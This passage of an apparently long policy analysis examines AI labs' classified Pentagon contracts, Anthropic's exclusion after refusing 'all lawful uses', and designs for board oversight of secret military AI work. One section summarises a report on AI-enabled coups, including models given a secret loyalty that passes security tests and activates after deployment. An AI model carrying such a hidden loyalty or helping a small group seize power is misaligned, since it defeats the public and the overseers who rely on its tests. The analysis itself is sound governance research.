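| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans | No use by military intelligence agencies without a new agreement | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
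| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where existing rules require a human | Impossible with cloud-only deployment | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight |
| Safety filters | Nothing published | OpenAI has full discretion | Google adjusts them on request |
| Cleared safety researchers | Nothing published | "In the loop" | None reported |
| Ending the contract for a breach | Nothing published | OpenAI could do so | None reported |

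On these terms, OpenAI's safety team looks much better placed than Google's. Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged Google's contract weaker, but OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, while Google's terms leaked. Bullock warned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

Even less is known about xAI. It agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems in February 2026 and, like the others, accepted all lawful uses. Neither the company nor the Pentagon has published the terms.

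### What a refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying the military when it refused similar terms. According to LexBlog, the Pentagon adopted a policy in January 2026 that AI suppliers' usage rules should set no limits beyond those in statute, and planned to write "any lawful use" into its contracts. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for national security customers but would not give up two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

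Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The government then went further than letting the contract lapse and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

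Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The California judge called the government's supporting record "slim" and overturned the ban in August. But on September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other law, a 2018 act on procurement security. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar panel decisions before.

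Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit panel's ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A board considering a refusal would be unwise to assume that only the contract is at risk.

Anthropic's case may exaggerate the usual consequences of refusing a Pentagon demand, though. Officials disliked Anthropic for other reasons, and one told Axios that the problem with Amodei was "ideological" (*OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, 2026). If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal" clause is right, OpenAI turned down a Pentagon demand that same winter and still got its deal. The exclusion didn't ruin Anthropic either. Google was investing up to $40 billion in the company that spring, and Anthropic listed its shares in November.

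### What a cleared researcher may report

Suppose one of OpenAI's cleared researchers sees analysts on a classified network using the model to rank people for surveillance, and some of those people appear to be Americans. Her manager and most of the directors lack clearance. This example is invented, but any lab that sends safety staff into classified work could face the same problem.

She can speak freely to colleagues who have clearances and need the information for the same contract. She can also tell the chief executive and the chair if they have the right access.

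She can also go to the government. The officials who run the project already have access, but they may have ordered the use that worries her. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates misconduct separately from the commands, can receive classified complaints through secure channels. That office would be well suited to deciding whether the surveillance was illegal. It would have more trouble handling a complaint that the model was unreliable or that a lawful use was unwise.

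She may share only unclassified information with her manager, the uncleared directors or an uncleared company lawyer. Her secrecy agreement binds her even if the manager is responsible for the model's safety and asks her a direct question. She can't get around it by leaving out names, because even a general description of how analysts use the system could be classified. She may tell a journalist no more than she may tell her manager, and OpenAI's confidentiality rules might allow less.

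#### An unclassified warning

A warning could still contain something useful. The researcher might write:

> I have a serious safety concern about a government deployment, which I cannot describe here. I ask that a director with the necessary access hear it within two weeks. I recommend that we not expand the deployment before then.

The note reveals neither the customer nor the use. OpenAI has announced its classified work, so the note's existence wouldn't reveal much either. But at a lab whose only classified project was unacknowledged, the same note could reveal that the project existed.

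The researcher would need to have the wording of her complaint checked before sending it. The company's security officer could help, but only the government can settle a doubtful case. The customer might then learn of the complaint before her board did, and could delay it by reviewing it slowly.

A lab could avoid some of this by agreeing on a form with the government in advance. Each month, the researcher would state whether she had examined the version of the model in use, whether anyone had refused her request for records, whether she had an unresolved objection and whether she recommended continuing. Because she would file the form whether or not anything was wrong, only a change in her answers would reveal anything. Officials might still reject the form for secret contracts because of that, while accepting it for acknowledged ones.

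The directors couldn't tell from such a form whether she was right. They could refuse to expand the work, ask officials to give another director access, or ask the inspector general to investigate. If nobody on the board could hear the details, they would have to decide whether to give up a large contract on one employee's word. Most boards would hesitate, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

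#### Proving a breach

The use that concerns her might not be a breach of contract. Under the March amendment, she would have to show that the surveillance was intentional, and she might learn from a log what an analyst searched for but not why. Her case would be weaker still under Google's reported terms, because the company may have no remedy for a use that violates a "should not" clause.

The value of OpenAI's right to terminate the agreement depends on whether the company can learn of a breach and prove it. If OpenAI ended the agreement and the government denied any breach, the evidence would be secret, and a court might decline to hear the case, as the Supreme Court did in a dispute over the Navy's stealth aircraft.

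At Anthropic, information about military use hasn't reliably reached even the chief executive. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he didn't know, The Intercept reported. The military got access to Anthropic's model through Palantir's software, so he may have had no way to find out. His answer doesn't establish whether any of his cleared staff knew, or whether they could have told him.

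### Staff objections and signs of internal review

Employees without clearances have objected to the contracts rather than to particular uses. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter to Pichai. The signatories argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harm only by refusing all classified work, because it couldn't see what happened on isolated networks. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

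Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to stop the deal. He called it "shameful" that Google had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had also drafted a proposal for a review body of senior staff to advise on military contracts, but he says policy staff never gave him an assessment of it. He has since left the company.

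Another DeepMind researcher, who spoke to Nolan anonymously, said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. An internal memo defended work with the military without explicitly acknowledging the agreement. Google confirmed the deal to the press, so classification can't explain why it wasn't clearer with employees.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned after the February agreement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed" and later apologized for how "sloppy and opportunistic" it was. Public anger and staff dissent probably did more than any formal safety review to produce the March amendment, which followed within days.

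These accounts are good evidence of what staff knew and how management treated them, but poor evidence about the classified systems, because none of these critics is known to have seen one in use. They also come from people who cared enough to speak out, and employees who supported the contracts had less reason to talk to reporters.

#### Did boards or safety committees review the deals?

No published record appears to show that a board or safety committee at any of the four labs reviewed the lab's classified agreement before the company signed it. OpenAI comes closest to describing a review. It says it originally stayed out of classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready", then worked on them until it was satisfied. It doesn't say who made that judgment.

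*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI also spent months considering whether its employees would accept an earlier, unclassified deployment of ChatGPT for "all lawful uses". This suggests that management took staff opinion seriously as a constraint, but it isn't evidence that anyone independent of management examined the risks.

At least one member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Paul Nakasone, would have understood the customer, because he once led US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced in March that its services wouldn't go to agencies like the NSA. The contract doesn't contradict the announcement, since Cyber Command isn't the NSA, but a committee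 that reviewed only the February agreement would have missed other military work. It isn't publicly known whether Nakasone or his colleagues reviewed either contract.

Google offers the one clear example of an internal review that changed a military project. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had advanced. Google cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records obtained by Bloomberg show the decision followed an ethics review.

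The reviewers in that case knew what the product was for. The April agreement gave the military a general model for any lawful purpose, so there was no particular use to review. If officials later used the model to help direct a drone swarm, Google's reviewers might never learn of it. Broad contracts can weaken a safety review even when every reviewer has a clearance, unless someone examines the uses as they arise.

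### What the redactions conceal

Some of the missing pages could considerably change these conclusions. Later versions of the 2025 contracts added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted their descriptions. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so some of the redactions may protect the labs' commercial interests. A lab could waive its confidentiality and publish more, unless the Pentagon objected.

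The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but those companies may still have oversight rights. OpenAI's section appeared only in its contract for classified networks, and in September the government still hadn't released Google's and xAI's contracts for those networks.

Congress has had trouble getting the contracts too. Warren, who counted eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and any differences between them. One of the eight companies, Reflection, had never publicly released a model, so outside researchers had nothing to test.

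Even an unredacted contract would show only what a safety team was entitled to do. If the oversight section of OpenAI's contract gave the company's researchers access to every prompt, an outsider still wouldn't know whether anyone had read them, how often a classifier had blocked a request, or what happened when a researcher objected. That information would be in usage logs and internal messages on classified systems, which a request for contracts wouldn't cover.

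## Whether private boards should have this authority and how it could work

A safety committee or benefit trust that wants a say over classified work needs both a security clearance and an answer to people who think a private company has no right to judge what the military does in secret.

### The democratic objection

Voters elect the president and Congress but not an AI lab's directors. Opponents of a company veto want Congress to write the rules for military AI, inspectors general and congressional committees to investigate abuses, and courts to settle disputes. A board that blocks a lawful project overrides all of these institutions, and it may know less than they do. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the capabilities that no private company can replicate, so directors might reject a program without understanding the threat it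 is meant to address.

In December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help, because of its limits on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with Anthropic's view instead described an offer the company had made on missile defense.

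Whichever account is right, the example is a much stronger argument against letting a company switch off a system in use than against letting it turn down work in advance. A company that declines a contract leaves the government free to hire a competitor, so one lab's refusal is closer to conscientious objection than to a veto over public policy. That would change if only one lab had a good enough model, or if all of them refused.

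The objection also assumes that elected officials are overseeing the work. Rozenshtein (2026) complained in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the rules were emerging from "ad hoc haggling" instead of legislation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wrote that the law wasn't keeping up with the technology but that this "doesn't mean DoD has a blank check" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Paul Nakasone, the OpenAI director who once led the NSA, said in March that lawmakers needed to start thinking about how to monitor military AI (Axios, *Not a supply chain risk*). Axios found that Congress was still far from passing safeguards in late April, though outside groups hoped to add some to the annual defense bill.

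If Congress passed detailed rules and enforced them, a board would have less reason to impose its own. Until then, if boards leave the matter to elected officials, the president's appointees will make most of the decisions.

### Suppliers as a second check

The best-known scholarly case for using companies as a check on secret government work is *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020), by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. The paper begins with the limitations of the people who usually monitor this work for the public. Congressional committees often lack the incentive to challenge security agencies, and sometimes the experience. Judges doubt their own competence and defer to officials. Leakers usually break the law, and whistleblowers who follow the rules often suffer for it.

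Deeks adds technology companies, local governments and foreign allies to this list of "secrecy surrogates". Companies have leverage because the government needs their help, and they have commercial reasons to use that leverage. They lose money when they act on bad intelligence, and they risk losing customers if the public learns that they helped with something illegal.

They can also object without leaking. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said officials often told the company it would agree with their restrictions on the Chinese firm Huawei if it knew what they knew. Microsoft asked to see the evidence. In 2019 Adam Schiff, then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said he had first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns from a Microsoft representative at a public conference.

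Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, applies the argument to AI. Secrecy hides a program from outsiders, and the model's opacity hides its reasoning even from people with access. Patel's 2025 review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, describes some consequences. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a model. Members of Congress may not learn that an AI tool produced a key intelligence report, so they won't know which failures to investigate.

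Most of the book's remedies are for Congress rather than companies. Deeks proposes a law restricting high-risk systems, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and reports to Congress like those for covert action. Patel welcomes the reports but doubts that the covert action model fits, because it is designed for separate, identifiable operations. A battlefield system may run all day, and Congress would have to choose which of the system's decisions to hear about.

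Neither writer treats companies as a reliable check on the government. Deeks warned in 2020 that a company might keep quiet to protect its contracts, or because its staff used to work for the agencies they would have to criticize. The government also chooses what to share and can stop sharing when it no longer needs the company. Patel is more pessimistic and thinks AI companies are unlikely to act as a check because they have pushed so hard for the security agencies to adopt AI. Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" the February after Patel wrote counts against that prediction, but the other three labs with Pentagon contracts at the time all accepted some version of that term.

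AI labs are also in a weaker position than most of the companies in Deeks's 2020 examples. Those companies could challenge officials about hacking because they had seen it on their own networks or their customers'. A lab that hands over a model for use on a classified network can't see what happens there. Deeks's work therefore gives good support for admitting someone from the lab who can ask questions and object, but less for letting a board veto projects it can't see.

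### Separating use from product safety

Another position is that the government should decide how to use a model and the lab should be responsible for whether it works, just as the government decides where to fly a bomber and the manufacturer is responsible for its wings. In Michael's missile example, Anthropic would have no say over whether to shoot, but it would have to warn the Pentagon if its model might mistake an airliner for a missile. This division also suits safety teams, which know a lot about how models fail and perhaps nothing about military strategy.

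The line between a product's design and its use is hard to draw because many safeguards affect both. A model's refusal to help build a bomb is a product feature that also limits how the model can be used. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" to ensure that the person supervising an AI weapon has time to think, Axios reported. Such a rule would affect both the design of the software and the way soldiers fight.

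Error rates raise the same difficulty. Suppose an intelligence agency asks a lab to adapt its model for a compartmented program that reads intercepted messages and flags people for closer monitoring. The program covers 10 million people, of whom 100 are of interest. The model correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others.

That sounds accurate, but it produces about 10,000 wrong flags, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged are of genuine interest. The model may be a useful filter if an analyst checks every flag before anything happens, but it is dangerously defective if a flag automatically stops someone from boarding a plane. The lab can't judge whether its product is safe without knowing how the agency will use it.

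A reasonable compromise would let the lab ask only the questions about use that it needs answered to judge the product. The agency would have to explain what happens after a flag, but not why it is interested in these particular people.

### Secret projects and concentrated power

Some researchers worry less about mistakes than about who controls the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, describe three ways in which a small group could use advanced AI to seize power:

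- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with AI systems loyal only to them.
- People inside an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect after deployment.
- A few people could get exclusive access to capabilities, such as planning cyberattacks or designing weapons, that nobody else can match.

Compartments make all of this easier because fewer people can notice it. For example, the surveillance model described above could also produce a list of a president's political opponents.

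The Forethought report can be used to support both sides of the argument over vetoes. A lab's refusal could protect the public if government leaders are seeking power, but the public needs government testers if the lab's own executives have hidden a loyalty in the model. The report recommends that labs audit their models for secret loyalties and share access with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier, although a government that does so can ignore a refusal from any one of them.

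This argument is about future systems, and nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup. It is a good reason to make sure that people who answer to different institutions know about each secret project, but a weaker reason to give any one institution, including a lab's board, the final decision.

### Five designs and one request

The surveillance request can serve as a test of how a board's check might work. The agency wants to train the model on intercepted messages and to stop it from refusing to profile people. Officials say the targets are foreigners abroad, but some of the messages come from Americans who wrote to them. Only the chief executive, the chair and three engineers at the lab hold clearances.

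The table shows what each design would add. None adds the power to appoint or remove people, because a board can already dismiss the chief executive.

| Design | Know of the work | Approve it beforehand | Stop it | What the government must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee | Members only | Yes, if the board delegates this | Yes, if the board delegates this | Clearances and access for each member |
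| Approval by category | Only which kinds are allowed | Whole categories | Future work, by changing the list | Limits on the work, but no new clearances |
| Certifications and counts | Totals and warnings | No | No | The wording that the lab may release |
| Pass-or-fail reviewer | The reviewer knows; the board gets the result | Yes, if the board requires a pass | Yes, if a fail triggers a pause | Access for the reviewer and release of the result |
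| Right to withdraw | No | No | The lab's own part | Exit terms in the contract |

#### A cleared committee

The board picks a committee of two or three independent directors, including at least one who understands AI, and asks the agency to sponsor their clearances. Officials must then give each of them access to the surveillance program. Before the lab commits to the work, the committee hears what the agency wants, reads any test results, and votes. It tells the rest of the board only whether it approves or declines. Lockheed's committee is a partial model, though its charter gives it no power to block a contract.

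Of the five designs, only this one lets directors ask follow-up questions, such as what happens after a flag and how long the agency keeps Americans' messages. They could also insist on written reasons for the program. Deeks (2019) argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that having to give reasons constrains officials and improves their decisions even when the public never sees the reasons.

The directors might still have to take the program's legality on trust. *Secret Law* (2018) concludes that the executive branch has enormous discretion to keep law itself secret. An agency could admit the directors to the program but withhold the legal opinion that authorizes it.

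Officials could also easily defeat the committee at the start by admitting only the chief executive and the chair, who may already want the contract. The board can guard against this by deciding in advance that the lab will decline any project unless the agency admits at least two independent members to it.

Capture is harder to prevent, since members rely on executives and officials for nearly everything they learn. If members object too often, the agency can decide they no longer need access. And because the committee reports so little, the other directors can't tell whether it reviewed the work carefully before approving it.

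#### Approval by category

A board can also act before anyone shares classified information. At an ordinary meeting, the directors list the kinds of work they permit, the kinds they forbid and the kinds they want to consider case by case. The lab gives the list to its government customers. When a classified request arrives, a cleared employee checks it against the list and turns it down if the work is forbidden.

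Every director can take part, and so can trustees or a parent charity. This design also meets the democratic objection better than the others, because the government knows the lab's limits from the start and can plan around them.

Much depends on how the board words its rules. A rule that permits foreign intelligence work and forbids domestic surveillance doesn't settle whether the lab can accept the surveillance request, because that work targets foreigners but also collects Americans' messages. An executive who wanted the contract would probably describe it as foreign intelligence.

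Limits on what the lab does to the model are harder to interpret loosely. The board could forbid training on private messages, ranking individuals, or supplying any version with weaker refusals than the public one. Any one of these limits would rule out the request as it stands, and the employee could apply them while knowing very little about the program's purpose.

The list also lets directors who have permitted training on intercepted messages guess that such a project may be under way, and ask whether the safety team has the staff for it. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) distinguishes government secrets partly by how many people know that they exist. Officials may dislike a detailed list because it lets directors guess that a secret project exists.

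The bigger risk is retaliation like Anthropic's exclusion. A lab could keep its list private and decline to bid on forbidden work. That would avoid a confrontation, but the government could no longer plan around the limits.

#### Certifications and counts

Under this design, a cleared officer gives the board an unclassified statement every quarter, after the government has checked the wording. The statement lists how many adapted models are in use, how many the safety team has tested and how many objections are unresolved.

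Technology companies already publish similar figures about government demands for data. According to Deeks, some went to court for the right to reveal how many secret surveillance orders they had received, with mixed results. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018) reports that Facebook received 32,716 requests from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017. Like Google and Twitter, it handed over at least some information in about 80% of cases. That could mean most requests were proper, or that the companies rarely resisted.

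A lab's figures would be even harder to interpret because they would be so small. If the surveillance project went ahead, the lab might report four adapted models instead of three, all tested, with no objections. Readers couldn't tell from those figures that the new work involved surveillance. If this were the lab's first secret project, officials might hide it by allowing the lab to report only a range, such as "zero to nine".

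The personal signature may be more useful than the numbers. An officer who certifies that the safety team has examined every adapted model takes a risk if the statement is false, and a refusal to sign would warn the directors without revealing classified information. But an officer who owes the job to the chief executive might sign anyway, and unless the board defines "examined", a five-minute check could count.

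#### A reviewer who reports pass or fail

Under this arrangement, the board writes a safety standard in advance, using no classified information. The lab and the agency agree on a reviewer who works for neither. The reviewer gets access to the program, tests the adapted model on the classified network and sends the board only the result.

For surveillance work, the standard might require that at least one in ten people flagged be of genuine interest, and that an analyst check every flag. The agency's model would fail, since fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are of genuine interest. The directors would learn that it had failed without learning what the program was for. But they also wouldn't know by how much it had failed, or whether a simple change would fix it. Reporting the result for each part of the standard would help them but reveal more about the program.

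The reviewer needs a third possible answer, "not reviewed". Otherwise the directors might mistake silence for a pass while the reviewer is still waiting for access.

Few people have both the clearances and the skill to test an AI model, and a reviewer whose next assignment depends on the agency's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. The agency could also end a reviewer's access to the program. A permanent public body would be harder to pressure. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggests an expert oversight board, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members can see classified information. Patel supports the idea but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and far more resources to do the job itself.

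A reviewer is probably the best substitute for a committee when directors are unlikely to get clearances. The reviewer gives them a technical judgment they couldn't easily make themselves, and the government has to release only a word or two.

#### A right to withdraw

A useful exit clause would let the board end the work without proving a breach, since the proof would be classified. The lab might give 90 days' notice, during which the agency could keep using the model. The agency would then have to delete the adapted version. The notice period would also address Michael's missile example, because the lab couldn't switch anything off during an attack.

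The right to withdraw is nearly useless by itself, because directors who know nothing about a project have no reason to leave it. It works better alongside a reviewer. For example, the contract could let the lab give notice if the model fails a review and nobody fixes the problem within a month. If the lab withdrew, the agency would probably take its surveillance program to another supplier. The lab would no longer be responsible, but the people the program wrongly flags might be no better off.

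No contract can rule out retaliation under other laws. During the dispute with Anthropic, officials warned that they could use the Defense Production Act to gain more authority over its products without its approval, according to PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

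The June order followed official concern about the model's hacking abilities, and the government later lifted it without explanation. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. That suspicion may be unfair, but a board considering withdrawal would have to take it into account.

### Government evaluators inside the labs

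Congress is considering whether to put government inspectors inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would embed government evaluators in the companies. They would test models before any internal or external deployment.
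- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, who is now a senator, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Rep. Lori Trahan, would also rely on independent organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs said "no industry gets to police itself". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had urged the Senate to require independent audits of AI models.

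#### Would an evaluator see the surveillance program?

Government employees should be easier to clear than a lab's trustees. They don't need the company to sponsor them, and testing a model for a federal regulator is clearly a government function. But the officials who run the surveillance program could still refuse to admit someone from the Commerce Department. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention classified work, so the final text would need to address this.

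An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can fail to cover such a program. The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and excludes "lawful federal activity". A program that wrongly flagged 10,000 people for monitoring would probably fall below those thresholds and also come under the exclusion. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the definition may have changed.

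Lawmakers can write classified testing into a bill. A 2025 proposal would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models, partly in classified tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

An evaluator also needs enough staff and the power to say no. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which federal testers couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if the testers missed a deadline. The SAFE AI Act would let the government block a release, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

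#### Supplement or replacement

A government evaluator with access could replace the pass-or-fail reviewer on product safety and might do the job better. It could compare models from several labs, and labs wouldn't have to negotiate access with every customer.

An evaluator couldn't replace the board's decision about whether to take part. The surveillance model would pass if it met the government's standards and the program was lawful, even if most of the directors thought the company shouldn't help profile people. The evaluator would also answer to the president, as the intelligence agency does. Deeks looked for checks outside the executive branch because officials inside it can use secrecy to hide their mistakes. Rivalry between departments might give the evaluator some independence, but probably not enough when the president wants the program.

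By the reasoning of the Blue Bell ruling, directors would still have to do their own oversight once a federal inspector was on site, though they might be tempted to stop asking questions.

Congress could instead require the evaluators to tell a lab's directors, in unclassified form, whether they had examined every adapted model and whether any had failed. The directors would still know nothing about the surveillance program, but they would no longer depend entirely on the chief executive to learn that something was wrong.
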